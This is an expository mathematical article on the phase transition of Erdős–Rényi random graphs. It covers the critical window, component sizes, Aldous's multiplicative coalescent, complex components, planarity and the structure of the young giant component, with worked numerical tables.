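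The largest component of the remainder has order log n, as in any subcritical graph. Its size even depends on the same α, because α = c − 1 − log c equals −1 − log(c e^(−c)), and c e^(−c) has the same value for c and for x. The leading term for the second-largest component is therefore (log n)/α, in line with the order that *Components, large and small, are as they should be II* (2024) gives. Since α increases with c above 1, the second-largest component shrinks as the giant grows. For a million vertices, the count of trees gives the following typical sizes:

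| c | Average degree outside the giant | α | Second-largest component (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.0047 | about 500 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.0177 | about 195 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.0945 | about 52 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.307 | about 20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.901 | about 8 |

When there is a single giant component, the others are not always this small. According to *Components, large and small, are as they should be II*, Krivelevich, Lubetzky and Sudakov constructed sparse networks whose random subgraphs have a second-largest component of order at least n^a, for any a below 1. This is far larger than log n, though still a vanishing share of the graph.

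In the Erdős–Rényi process, the second-largest component shrinks because new edges are more likely to touch larger components, so these tend to join the giant sooner. Each new edge touches a given tree of k vertices with probability about 2k/n. Erdős and Rényi showed that the number of further edges added until one touches the tree has approximately an exponential distribution with mean n/(2k), however long the tree has already existed. In a graph with a million vertices, a tree of 20 vertices lasts for about 25,000 more edges on average, and an isolated vertex for about 500,000.

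## How wide is the transition, and why is its width n^(-1/3)?

The transition happens in a range of average degrees around 1, called the critical window, whose width has order n^(−1/3). For a graph with a million vertices, n^(−1/3) is 0.01, which corresponds to 5,000 edges on either side of 500,000. Within the window, the largest components have order n^(2/3). Below it, the largest component is much smaller than n^(2/3), and the next few are about as large. Above it, one component is much larger than n^(2/3), and all the others are much smaller.

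### Where the giant stops standing out

Let ε be the distance of the average degree c from 1, so c = 1 + ε just above the threshold. Taking logarithms in the survival equation 1 − y = e^(−cy) gives y + y²/2 + … = (1 + ε)y, so y ≈ 2ε when ε is small. The giant component therefore has about 2εn vertices.

The other components become larger as ε shrinks. The number of trees with k vertices is proportional to k^(−5/2) e^(−αk), where α is about ε²/2 for small ε. The exponential factor is 0.95 for a tree with 0.1/ε² vertices, but 0.00005 for one with 20/ε² vertices. The other components can therefore reach sizes of order 1/ε² but are rarely much larger.

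In a set of lecture slides, *The Erdős-Rényi Phase Transition*, Spencer (2007) explains the width of the window by comparing these two sizes. The giant stands out only if 2εn is much larger than 1/ε², which means that ε must be much larger than n^(−1/3). For a billion vertices, the sizes are:

| ε | Giant component, 2εn | Ordinary components, 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200,000,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 20,000,000 | 10,000 |
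| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 200,000 | 100,000,000 |

The two are equal at ε ≈ 0.0008, where both are about 1.6 million, or 1.6 n^(2/3). At ε = 0.0001, the supposed giant would be smaller than many ordinary components, so there is no separate giant. Components of 100 million vertices don't occur there either, because the power k^(−5/2) already limits the largest component to order n^(2/3).

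### Luck against depletion

The same width follows from the search that finds a component one vertex at a time. At c = 1, each explored vertex leads to one new vertex on average at first, but as the unseen vertices run short, this falls to about 1 − k/n after k steps. Over the first k steps, this depletion costs the search about k²/(2n) active vertices in total. Meanwhile, chance raises or lowers the number of active vertices by about √k. For a billion vertices:

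| Steps, k | Typical fluctuation, √k | Loss from depletion, k²/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |

With luck, a search can continue for about a million steps, but after that depletion outweighs any realistic amount of luck. The random fluctuation after k steps and the loss from depletion are of the same order when k^(3/2) is of order n, so the largest components at c = 1 have order n^(2/3).

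If the average degree is 1 + ε instead of 1, the search gains an extra εk active vertices over k steps. After a million steps, the gain is 100 vertices at ε = 0.0001, which is small next to the random fluctuation of 1,000. At ε = 0.01 the gain is 10,000, which is much larger than the fluctuation. The two are equal at ε = 0.001, which is n^(−1/3) when n is a billion.

Mathematicians write the average degree near the threshold as c = 1 + λn^(−1/3), so that λ measures the distance from 1 in units of n^(−1/3). The critical window is the range of average degrees for which λ stays bounded as n grows.

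### The width in edges

Since p = c/n, changing the average degree c by n^(−1/3) changes the edge probability by n^(−4/3). It also changes the number of edges, cn/2, by n^(2/3)/2.

| Vertices | Average degree | Edge probability | Edges | Share of the n/2 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.01 | 10^(−8) | 5,000 | 1% |
| 10^9 | 0.001 | 10^(−12) | 500,000 | 0.1% |
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 10^(−16) | 50,000,000 | 0.01% |

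A larger graph needs more edges to cross the window, but those edges are a smaller fraction of the edges it already has. This fraction shrinks much faster than the corresponding fraction for connectedness, which shrinks only like 1/log n.

The window has no exact endpoints, because the definition allows any bounded λ. In the anniversary survey, Spencer simulates the range from λ = −4 to λ = 4, and one component is clearly dominant by the end. For a million vertices, this range runs from 480,000 to 520,000 edges. For 10^12 vertices, it covers average degrees from 0.9996 to 1.0004.

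The window is still wide enough that the choice of model makes little difference. In G(n,p) with a million vertices, the number of edges has a standard deviation of about 707, which corresponds to a shift in λ of only 0.14. With 10^12 vertices, a one-standard-deviation change shifts λ by 0.014.

### A short proof at the critical point

The branching process also suggests the order n^(2/3) at c = 1. According to Spencer, a family with an average of one child per member reaches at least k members with probability about 0.80/√k. If components behaved the same way, about 0.80n/√k vertices would lie in components with at least k vertices. Any such component contains at least k vertices itself, so one is unlikely to exist when k is much larger than 0.80n/√k, which happens when k is much larger than n^(2/3).

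Nachmias and Peres (2010), in *The Critical Random Graph, with Martingales*, use this idea to give a short proof that at c = 1 the largest component has more than An^(2/3) vertices with probability at most 6/A^(3/2), for any A above 1.

The proof compares the number of active vertices with a random walk that starts at 1. At each step, the walk goes up by the number of new neighbours a vertex would have among n candidates, then down by 1. This number has mean 1, so the walk is fair. The real search never has more than n candidates, so the walk can be set up to stay at or above the number of active vertices. The proof then fixes a height H and stops the walk when it hits 0 or reaches H.

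The walk is fair, so its expected position when it stops is still 1. This expectation is at least H times the probability that the walk reaches H, so that probability is at most 1/H.

The walk is also unlikely to last very long. Each step increases the expected square of the walk's position by the variance of one step, which is just under 1, so the expected number of steps is close to the expected square of the final position. The final position is around H with probability at most 1/H and is otherwise 0, so its expected square is at most about H. Nachmias and Peres allow for the last step overshooting H and show that the expected number of steps is at most H + 3. The probability that the walk takes H² steps or more is therefore at most (H + 3)/H², which is at most 2/H when H is 3 or more.

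If the component of a given vertex has more than H² vertices, the walk can't have hit 0 within H² steps. It has either reached H or stayed between 0 and H throughout, which happens with probability at most 1/H + 2/H = 3/H. With k = H², the probability that a given vertex lies in a component of more than k vertices is at most 3/√k.

The rest of the proof follows the heuristic. The expected number of vertices in components larger than k is at most 3n/√k. If any such component exists, the actual number exceeds k, so one exists with probability at most 3n/k^(3/2). Setting k = An^(2/3) gives a bound of 3/A^(3/2), and rounding H to a whole number at most doubles the bound.

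For a billion vertices, the theorem limits the probability of a component with more than 10 million vertices to 19 percent, and with more than 100 million to 0.6 percent. These limits are far too generous because the walk ignores depletion. A second theorem in the paper takes depletion into account and gives the bound

(4/A) e^(−A²(A−4)/32)

for A above 8 and n above 1,000. The limit for 10 million vertices drops from 19 percent to about 3 in a billion.

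The exponent grows like A³ because a search lasts An^(2/3) steps only if random fluctuation offsets depletion. Over that many steps, depletion reduces the number of active vertices by A²n^(1/3)/2, while the typical fluctuation is √A n^(1/3). The required fluctuation is therefore about A^(3/2)/2 standard deviations, which has probability roughly e^(−A³/8) under the normal distribution.

Nachmias and Peres also bound the probability that the largest component is small. They prove that it has fewer than δn^(2/3) vertices with probability at most 15δ^(3/5), if δ is below 1/10 and n is above 200/δ^(3/5). They let the search continue from one component to the next until the number of active vertices reaches a height h. They then show that this number probably stays above 0 for another δn^(2/3) steps, which requires a component with at least that many vertices. A larger h makes the number more likely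 to stay above 0 but less likely to reach h in the first place, and the best compromise is of order δ^(1/5) n^(1/3).

This bound is weak. It is informative only when δ is below about 0.011, and for a billion vertices it shows only that the largest component has fewer than 1,000 vertices with probability at most 24 percent. Counting trees gives a much smaller probability. At c = 1, a graph with a billion vertices has on average about eight trees with 100,000 vertices or more, so the chance that it has none is about 2 in 10,000. But the two theorems have the advantage of holding for specific values of n, not just in the limit.

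The paper extends both results to the whole critical window. For positive λ, the upper bound applies only when A > 2λ + 3. This condition is consistent with the size of the giant component, which is about 2εn = 2λn^(2/3).

### The error in the 1960 paper

Erdős and Rényi proved only half of this result. Their theorem on the largest tree implies that the largest component has at least order n^(2/3), but a component with cycles could be larger, and cycles are no longer negligible at c = 1. They calculated that the components with exactly one cycle together contain on average order n^(2/3) vertices, the same order as the largest tree.

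Their paper also gave the order n^(2/3) for too wide a range of N, the number of edges. It required only that N be asymptotic to n/2, meaning that N divided by n/2 tends to 1, so N could differ from n/2 by any amount that is small compared with n. Bollobás pointed out in 1984 that this claim is "not true", although it does hold at exactly n/2 edges.

For example, N = n/2 + n^0.8 is asymptotic to n/2. With 10^12 vertices, this means adding about 4 billion edges to 500 billion, an increase of 0.8 percent. The largest component then has about 16 billion vertices, which is 160 times n^(2/3) (100 million). Its size is still not of order n, because its share of the graph tends to zero as n grows. With 4 billion edges fewer than n/2, counting trees gives a largest component of only about 200,000 vertices, far below n^(2/3), and its size is of order n^0.4 log n.

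The largest component can therefore have order n^a for any a between 0 and 1, if the number of edges approaches n/2 at a suitable rate. The double jump, in which the order takes only three values, appears only if c stays fixed while n grows, because any fixed c other than 1 eventually lies outside the shrinking window.

### Four new vertices per edge

Bollobás also found the size of the giant component close to the threshold. With n/2 + s edges, it has about 4s vertices, provided that s is small compared with n and at least √(log n) n^(2/3). This agrees with the branching process estimate of 2εn vertices, because s additional edges raise the average degree by ε = 2s/n, which makes 2εn equal to 4s.

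The giant thus gains about four vertices with each new edge. Bollobás explained this steady growth heuristically. If the giant has L vertices, a new edge connects it to an outside vertex with probability about 2L/n, and the giant then gains that vertex's whole component. The graph outside the giant has an average degree of about 1 − ε, so this component has 1/ε vertices on average. The expected gain per edge is 2L/(εn) = L/s, so L grows in proportion to s. The heuristic does not determine the factor of 4, which Bollobás found by matching L to the known size of the giant at larger s.

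With a billion vertices and c = 1.01, a new edge has about a 4 percent chance of enlarging the giant component, and it adds 100 vertices on average when it does. At c = 1.001, the chance falls to 0.4 percent, but the average gain rises to 1,000 vertices.

The rate declines as the giant grows, because the components outside it become smaller. The survival equation gives a gain of about 3.1 vertices per edge at c = 1.1, 2.4 at c = 1.2 and 0.5 at c = 2. The rule of 4s is therefore accurate only near the threshold. At c = 1.1 it gives a giant of 200,000 vertices out of a million, but the actual size is about 176,100.

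The critical window has a width of order n^(2/3) edges, but Bollobás's condition on s meant that his theorem applied only √(log n) times further out. For a billion vertices, the window's width is a multiple of 1 million edges, while the theorem applied at multiples of 4.6 million. *Edge percolation on a random regular graph of low degree* (2008), which deals with the same question for networks where every vertex has the same degree, credits Łuczak with removing the logarithmic factor. Łuczak's paper appeared in 1990, thirty years after Erdős and Rényi described the double jump.

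Kang's slides *Phase transition in random graphs* (2013) state the complete result in terms of the ratio s/n^(2/3). The size of the largest component is much smaller than n^(2/3) if this ratio tends to minus infinity, of order n^(2/3) if it tends to a constant, and about 4s if it tends to infinity.

These early proofs were long because they counted components with cycles. Bollobás and Riordan later showed that a comparison with branching processes is enough all the way down to the window. They also remarked, with surprise, that counting only trees would have worked.

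### Just below and just above the window

Two further regimes, which Spencer calls "barely subcritical" and "barely supercritical", lie between the critical window and the fixed values of c in the 1960 theorem. In both, ε tends to zero as n grows, but more slowly than n^(−1/3), so εn^(1/3) tends to infinity.

In the barely subcritical regime, where c = 1 − ε, every component is a tree or has exactly one cycle. *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window* (Nachmias and Peres, 2007) gives a simple proof that the largest component has about 2ε^(−2) log(nε³) vertices. The next-largest components have the same size to leading order.

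The formula comes from the size distribution of ordinary components. The graph has on the order of nε³ components with about 1/ε² vertices, and beyond that size the number of components falls by a factor of e for every additional 2/ε² vertices. After log(nε³) such steps, only about one component is left. When ε = λn^(−1/3), nε³ equals λ³, so the regime ends once λ is close to 1, because the logarithm is then close to zero and the graph no longer has many components of size 1/ε².

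In the barely supercritical regime, where c = 1 + ε, one component has about 2εn vertices. By the duality principle, the others have the same sizes as components in the barely subcritical regime. *On the Critical Window for Adaptable 2-Colorability* (2026) states these sizes in terms of λ. The largest component has order λn^(2/3) and all others have at most order n^(2/3) λ^(−2) log λ, so the gap between them grows with λ.

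A graph with a billion vertices at λ = −10 and λ = 10 shows the contrast:

| | c = 0.99 | c = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 495,000,000 | 505,000,000 |
| Largest component | about 49,000 | about 19,700,000 |
| Second-largest component | somewhat below 49,000 | about 49,000 |

Adding 2 percent more edges makes the largest component about 400 times as large. The figures of 49,000 come from counting trees. The leading term, 2ε^(−2) log(nε³), gives 138,000, which is too high by a factor of nearly three.

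Apart from the giant, the graph with n/2 + s edges is very similar to the one with n/2 − s edges. Bollobás showed that it has almost the same small trees, only slightly fewer. In this example, the difference is about 2 percent, which is the share of vertices in the giant.

The giant is almost a tree at this stage. According to Janson and colleagues, the excess of edges over vertices outside the tree components is about (2/3)ε³n. For c = 1.01 and a billion vertices this is about 667, so a component of nearly 20 million vertices has only a few hundred more edges than vertices.

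Spencer's slides also explain why components of intermediate size disappear. In a search that survives its early stages, the number of active vertices after t steps averages εt − t²/(2n). This average rises to ε²n/2 after εn steps and returns to zero after 2εn. For the search to end halfway, a random fluctuation would have to cancel the peak. The typical fluctuation at that point is √(εn), so the peak is λ^(3/2)/2 standard deviations high, which is 0.5 at λ = 1, 4 at λ = 4 and about 16 at λ = 10.

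Spencer rules out two components with about 2εn vertices each by sprinkling in new edges. If each missing edge is added with probability n^(−4/3), about 4λ² new edges are expected between the two components, or 400 at λ = 10, so they would almost certainly merge into one component of about 4εn vertices. But sprinkling raises the average degree by only n^(−1/3), which is too little to produce a component of that size when λ is large.

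Near the threshold, Bollobás and Riordan's formula for the variance of the giant's size reduces to 2n/ε. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.71/λ^(3/2) times the size of the giant:

| λ | Average degree, n = 10^9 | Giant component, 2εn | Standard deviation, share of the giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 200,000,000 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 20,000,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.004 | 8,000,000 | 9% |
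| 1 | 1.001 | 2,000,000 | 71% |

The formulas no longer apply at λ = 1, because a normal distribution with the standard deviation they give would make the component's size negative in about one graph out of twelve. Nachmias and Peres characterise the window by this loss of predictability. Outside the window, the ratio of the largest component's size to its predicted size tends to 1, while inside it the size divided by n^(2/3) remains random, however large the graph is.

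## What does the graph look like during the transition?

During the transition, the graph has several components of order n^(2/3), whose relative sizes depend on chance. As the graph gains edges, these components merge until one is much larger than all the others. The first components with more than one cycle also appear at this stage. In most graphs, only one such component ever forms, and it grows into the giant component.

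### Sizes that stay random

Spencer notes that the relative sizes of the largest components remain random, however large n is, only inside the critical window. The two largest components may be nearly equal in size, or the largest may be three times the size of the next. The probability of each outcome approaches a constant between 0 and 1 as n grows.

Łuczak, Boris Pittel and John Wierman proved this in 1994. As Nachmias and Peres state the theorem, for any fixed λ and whole number m, the sizes of the m largest components, each divided by n^(2/3), converge jointly in distribution to m positive random numbers as n grows. The second, third and tenth largest components therefore all have order n^(2/3), like the largest.

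### How components merge

Suppose two components have a·n^(2/3) and b·n^(2/3) vertices, which gives ab·n^(4/3) pairs of vertices between them. Raising λ by a small amount Δλ raises the edge probability by Δλ·n^(−4/3), so the expected number of new edges between the two components is ab·Δλ. The powers of n cancel, so in large graphs of any size, components with relative sizes a and b merge at rate ab as λ increases.

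In a graph with a million vertices, raising λ by 0.1 means adding 500 edges. These edges have about a 10 percent chance of directly joining two given components of 10,000 vertices each (a = b = 1), and a 0.1 percent chance if the components have 1,000 vertices each.

In *Brownian Excursions, Critical Random Graphs and the Multiplicative Coalescent*, Aldous (1997) turned this rule into a random process called the multiplicative coalescent. In the version that describes random graphs, λ runs from minus infinity to infinity, and the component sizes shrink to zero as λ goes to minus infinity. It is not obvious that such a process exists, because there is no first moment at which to set the sizes.

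Measured in units of n^(2/3), the component sizes add up to n^(1/3), which tends to infinity, but the sum of their squares stays finite in the limit. A component of size a merges with one of size x at rate ax and then gains x. Its expected growth rate is therefore finite, since it equals a times the sum of the squares of the other sizes.

### A run with 100,000 vertices

Spencer followed the ten largest components in a simulated graph with 100,000 vertices. The table gives the sizes of the five largest at each stage, in units of n^(2/3), or about 2,154 vertices. Each increase of 1 in λ adds about 1,077 edges.

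| λ | Edges (approx.) | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 45,700 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 46,800 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 47,800 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 48,900 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 51,100 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
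| 2 | 52,200 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 53,200 | 4.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 54,300 | 5.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Up to λ = 0, the largest components are close in size and their order changes. The largest component at λ = −4 was the second largest at λ = −3, because the fifth and sixth largest had merged to form a larger one. Another component became the largest between λ = −2 and λ = −1. At λ = 0, the two largest components had about 800 and 780 vertices.

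The largest component then merged with the third and fifth, which more than doubled its size by λ = 1. At λ = 2 its relative size was 1.16, and another component was still comparable at 0.86. By the merging rule, these two merge at a rate of 1.16 × 0.86, or about 1, so the chance of a direct edge between them by λ = 3 was about 63 percent. Among the five largest components, the rule gives an average of about four new edges over the same interval, which is the minimum needed to connect them.

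By λ = 3, all five components had merged into one of size 4.21. They contributed 3.29 of that, and smaller components contributed the rest. The former sixth-largest component was now the second-largest, with a size of 0.22. After adding about 2 percent more edges, the largest component was 3.6 times as large as the previous largest, and the second-largest was a quarter of the size of the previous second-largest.

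At λ = 4, the largest component had about 12,700 vertices, roughly 25 times as many as the second largest. The survival equation predicts about 15,400 for a graph of this size, so the giant component grew somewhat later than usual in this run.

### The sizes as stretches of a random path

The merging rule describes how the sizes change but doesn't give their distribution at a given λ. Aldous found that distribution by following the search for components through the whole graph. When the search finishes one component, it continues from a vertex it has not yet reached. Aldous keeps a running total that starts at 0. For each explored vertex, the total rises by the number of new vertices found from it and then falls by 1.

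In the small graph with vertices A to G, a search from A finds B and C, so the total goes to 1. B leads to nothing new, so the total drops to 0. C leads to D, which keeps it at 0, and D leads to nothing new, which lowers it to −1. E leads to F, so the total stays at −1, and then F and G lead to nothing new and lower it to −2 and −3. The total first reaches −1 after four steps, −2 after six and −3 after seven. The gaps between these new minimums are 4, 2 and 1, which are the sizes of the three components.

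In a large graph near the threshold, this total looks like a continuous random path. After s·n^(2/3) steps, its value divided by n^(1/3) is approximately

W(s) + λs − s²/2.

The three parts represent luck, average degree and depletion:

- W(s) is Brownian motion, a continuous path whose random changes over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed. Its variance at s equals s. It represents luck in the number of new neighbours.
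- λs is the gain from an average degree above 1, or the loss from one below 1.
- −s²/2 is the loss from depletion, as unseen vertices run short.

The last two terms give the path an average slope, or drift, of λ − s. An excursion is a stretch during which the path stays above its previous minimum, and each excursion represents one component. Its length is the component's size in units of n^(2/3), and its height at any point is the number of active vertices in units of n^(1/3).

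At λ = −4, the drift is downward from the start, so the path keeps reaching new minimums and all excursions are short. At λ = 4, the drift alone would take the path up to 8 at s = 4 and back to 0 at s = 8. Random fluctuations rarely cancel a peak this high, so the path almost certainly has one excursion of length around 8, which represents the giant component. From s = 8 onwards, the drift starts at −4 and keeps falling, as it does from s = 0 when λ = −4, so the duality principle appears as a symmetry of the path.

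The same path W can be used for every λ. Raising λ tilts the path upward, so some points that were new minimums no longer are, and neighbouring excursions join. The excursion lengths then change according to the multiplicative coalescent.

Aldous's theorem completes the one from 1994 by identifying the limiting distribution. Nachmias and Peres call the argument "beautiful but not elementary" and note that it does not easily yield bounds for a particular n. In *Critical window for the configuration model* (2018), Dhara, van der Hofstad and colleagues extend the result to random networks in which every vertex has a prescribed degree. They find excursions of the same kind of path, with different constants, provided that the average cube of the degrees converges to a finite limit as the network grows.

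### When cycles accumulate

The path also determines how many cycles a component is likely to have. An edge between two active vertices is an extra edge, which closes a cycle without adding a vertex. Such edges are more likely when many vertices are active. Aldous shows that they occur at a rate equal to the path's height above its previous minimum, so the number in a component has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the area under the excursion. For large λ, the area under the longest excursion is about (2/3)λ³, or 43 at λ = 4.

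A component with one extra edge has exactly one cycle and as many edges as vertices. Janson and colleagues call a component complex if it has more edges than vertices, and they call the difference its excess. They calculated the probability that a large graph has no complex component, as well as the mean total excess of all its complex components:

| λ | No complex component | Mean total excess |
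|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 19.0 |

At λ = −3, 99.4 percent of graphs still have no complex component. The first one appears at λ = 0.81 on average. In 1,000 simulated runs with 20,000 vertices, it appeared slightly later, after about 10,331 edges, or λ = 0.9. It had about 1,440 vertices at that point, or 7 percent of the graph.

### How often a second complex component appears

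In 1988, students in Richard Karp's class simulated growing random graphs, and a rumour spread that none of the graphs had ever contained two complex components at once. The rumour led to the work by Janson and colleagues. If this were true of almost all large graphs, the first complex component would always become the giant, and the theory would be much simpler.

The rumour turned out to be a misunderstanding. The students had recorded their graphs only at n/2 edges and at certain other fixed times. At n/2 edges, a large graph has at most one complex component with probability 0.9957, but a second one may appear briefly soon afterwards. Janson and colleagues proved that the probability that a growing graph never has more than one complex component at a time tends to 5π/18, or about 0.873. Spencer's survey mistakenly gives this number as the probability that two complex components coexist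 at some point, which is about 0.127.

The number 5π/18 comes from following the excess upward one unit at a time. The total excess rises only when both ends of a new edge lie in components that already contain cycles. If there is one complex component, a second appears only when both ends lie in components with exactly one cycle. For a current excess of r, the probability that the next increase happens this way tends to

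5/((6r + 1)(6r + 5)).

Suppose a large random graph has exactly one complex component, meaning a component with more than one cycle, and that this component has r more edges than vertices. The probability that a second complex component forms before r increases is 6.5 percent for r = 1, 2.3 percent for r = 2 and 1.1 percent for r = 3. The probability that a second one never forms is the product of the complementary probabilities over all r, which equals 5π/18.

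The same calculation shows that exactly two complex components form separately in about 12 percent of graphs, and three in 0.6 percent. Of the 1,000 simulated runs, 897 never had more than one complex component at a time. This is a little above the expected 873, and the paper gives evidence that the probability of this falls towards its limit as n grows.

### When the graph stops being planar

A graph is planar if it can be drawn on a flat surface without any edges crossing. Trees and components with a single cycle are always planar, so only a complex component can make a graph nonplanar. Erdős and Rényi suspected in 1960 that a graph with n/2 edges is nonplanar with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but they could not calculate it.

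In *On the probability of planarity of a random graph near the critical point* (2012), Noy, Ravelomanana and Rué found the exact limiting probability that the graph is planar for every λ. They reduce each complex component in two steps, neither of which affects planarity. They first remove vertices of degree 1 repeatedly, which strips off the attached trees and leaves the core. They then replace each chain of degree-2 vertices with a single edge, which leaves the kernel. Inside the window, every kernel vertex has degree 3 with high probability, so a total excess of r gives a kernel with 2r vertices and 3r edges. Noy and colleagues then count how many of the possible kernels are planar.

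The smallest nonplanar kernel of this kind has six vertices in two groups of three, with an edge from each vertex to all three in the other group, and an excess of 3. At λ = 0, only about 3 percent of graphs have an excess of at least 3, and most of those are still planar, so the probability of planarity is 0.9978. At λ = −3, the probability that a graph is nonplanar is about one in ten million. At λ = 5, the mean excess is about 84, so the kernel has around 170 vertices, and the probability that the graph is planar is about one in two million.

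### The young giant component

Just above the window, the giant component has the same three layers of kernel, core and trees, but the kernel is now large. Ding, Kim, Lubetzky and Peres give a recipe for building such a component in *Anatomy of a young giant component in the random graph*. It applies when ε = c − 1 is much larger than n^(−1/3) but much smaller than n^(−1/4):

1. Draw Z from a normal distribution with mean (2/3)ε³n and variance ε³n, round it down, and take a random network with twice that many vertices, all of degree 3.
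2. Replace each edge with a path of random length, with mean 1/ε.
3. Attach to each vertex the family tree of a branching process in which individuals have 1 − ε children on average.

Any property that this construction has with high probability also holds with high probability for the real giant component.

For a graph with a billion vertices and c = 1.01, the layers have approximately these sizes:

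| Layer | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel vertices | (4/3)ε³n | 1,300 |
| Kernel edges | 2ε³n | 2,000 |
| Core vertices | 2ε²n | 200,000 |
| All vertices | 2εn | 20,000,000 |

Each kernel edge becomes a path of about 100 edges, and each core vertex is the root of a tree of about 100 vertices, including itself. About 99 percent of the giant component's vertices therefore lie outside the core, in these trees.

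In this example ε is slightly above n^(−1/4), which is 0.0056, so a more general version of the recipe applies, which allows some kernel vertices to have degree above 3. The difference is small, since a formula by Janson and colleagues implies that only about seven of the 1,300 kernel vertices have degree 4.

The long paths make the young giant component very spread out. Two random kernel vertices are typically about (1/ε) log(ε³n) edges apart, and the greatest distance between two vertices in the component is about three times that. For c = 1.01 and a billion vertices, these leading terms give roughly 700 and 2,100 edges.

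A random walk on the component, moving along a random edge at each step, also takes a long time to spread out. Its position becomes nearly independent of its starting point after a number of steps of order (1/ε³) log²(ε³n). This number falls from order n at the edge of the window to order log² n once ε is a fixed positive number.

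## Is the double jump a real discontinuity, and can it be seen coming?

The double jump is a discontinuity in the order of magnitude of the largest component, but not in the share of vertices it holds. In the limit of large n, that share is zero until the average degree c reaches 1, then rises from zero at an initial rate of about 2 per unit of c, so the curve has a corner at c = 1. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the graph, such as whether the largest component holds at least half of the vertices, can still switch from almost certainly no to almost certainly yes within a tiny range of c. The threshold can be seen coming, though the size of the largest component gives hardly any warning.

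### The exponent jumps

Suppose the largest component has n^a vertices. If c stays fixed while n grows, the exponent a tends to 0 for c below 1, to 2/3 at c = 1, and to 1 for c above 1. The limiting exponent is therefore a discontinuous function of c, and in this sense the double jump is real.

However, an exponent ignores constant factors. At c = 1.000001, the giant component of a sufficiently large graph contains only about 0.0002 percent of the vertices, yet its exponent is 1, the same as if it contained every vertex.

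### The share has a corner

Physicists call the quantity whose change marks a transition its order parameter. Here, it is the fraction of vertices in the largest component. A transition is discontinuous if the order parameter jumps at the critical point, as the density of water does when it boils, and continuous if it changes gradually. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues describe the Erdős–Rényi transition as continuous in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* (2011).

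The survival equation 1 − y = e^(−cy) shows why when one solves it for c instead of y:

c = −log(1 − y)/y = 1 + y/2 + y²/3 + …

Every share y between 0 and 1 therefore has its own value of c, and the giant component's share grows without jumps as c rises. When y is small, c is about 1 + y/2, so y is about 2(c − 1), which gives the slope of 2 just above the threshold.

| Share in the giant, y | Average degree, c | Edges beyond n/2, as a share of n |
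|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 1.054 | 2.7% |
| 25% | 1.151 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.386 | 19% |
| 90% | 2.558 | 78% |

Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, give the slope as 4 because they measure time by the number of edges divided by n, which is half the average degree. They define a true jump as one where the largest component goes from a vanishing share of the vertices to at least some fixed share δ while the process adds fewer than εn edges, however small ε is. Some modified processes jump in this sense, but the Erdős–Rényi process does not. Its largest component needs about 26,800 edges beyond n/2 to reach 10 percent of the vertices in a graph with a million vertices, and 26.8 million in a graph with a billion.

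The slope away from the threshold follows from counting what each new edge adds. Enriquez, Faraud and Lemaire (2023), in *The process of fluctuations of the giant component of an Erdős-Rényi graph*, extend Bollobás's heuristic for the young giant to every c above 1. In general, a new edge enlarges the giant with probability 2y(1 − y) and then adds 1/(1 − c(1 − y)) vertices on average. Raising c by one unit takes n/2 edges, so the share grows at the rate

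y′ = y(1 − y)/(1 − c(1 − y)).

Just above c = 1, the numerator is about 2(c − 1) and the denominator about c − 1, which again gives a slope of 2. The slope falls to 1.22 at c = 1.2 and 0.27 at c = 2, so the curve is steepest at its start.

Spencer relates this to percolation, the study of when randomly kept links of a network join into a large cluster. Physicists describe the start of such a curve by an exponent β, where the share grows like the β-th power of the distance from the threshold. Linear growth means β = 1, and Spencer notes that lattices of 19 or more dimensions have the same value. In *Phase Transitions for Modified Erdős–Rényi Processes*, Janson and Spencer also find a linear start when the process begins with a graph that already has edges, and when edges between isolated vertices are more likely than others.

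### A giant that grows out of nothing

The continuity can also be seen by using one set of random numbers to describe the graph at every c. In *A novel approach to the giant component fluctuations*, Corujo, Lemaire and Limic (2024) give each vertex a random number from the exponential distribution with mean 1. For a given c, the share of vertices whose number is at most cs, minus s, traces a path as s increases from 0. The lengths of the stretches where this path stays above its previous minimum have the same joint distribution as the component sizes, measured as shares of n.

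For large n, the path is close to 1 − e^(−cs) − s, which is also the share of active vertices in the idealised search of the giant component. This curve falls from the start if c is at most 1, but if c is slightly above 1, it first rises, forming a low hump from s = 0 to s = y. The hump's width is the giant's share of the vertices, which is zero at c = 1 and grows smoothly as c increases.

Corujo and colleagues use this to show that the actual share converges to y(c) uniformly over all c above any fixed value greater than 1. This means that the largest gap between the two over that range tends to zero as n grows. The only other facts they need are that the largest component never shrinks when edges are added and that the limiting curve is continuous.

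In a finite graph, the largest component grows in steps, since each edge adds either a whole component to it or nothing. The most a single edge can add is the second-largest component. Riordan and Warnke point out that, with high probability, the second-largest component holds a vanishing share of the vertices throughout the process. In Spencer's run with 100,000 vertices, it never exceeded about 1,850 vertices, or 1.9 percent of the graph, at the recorded stages.

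### Sharp answers on a smooth curve

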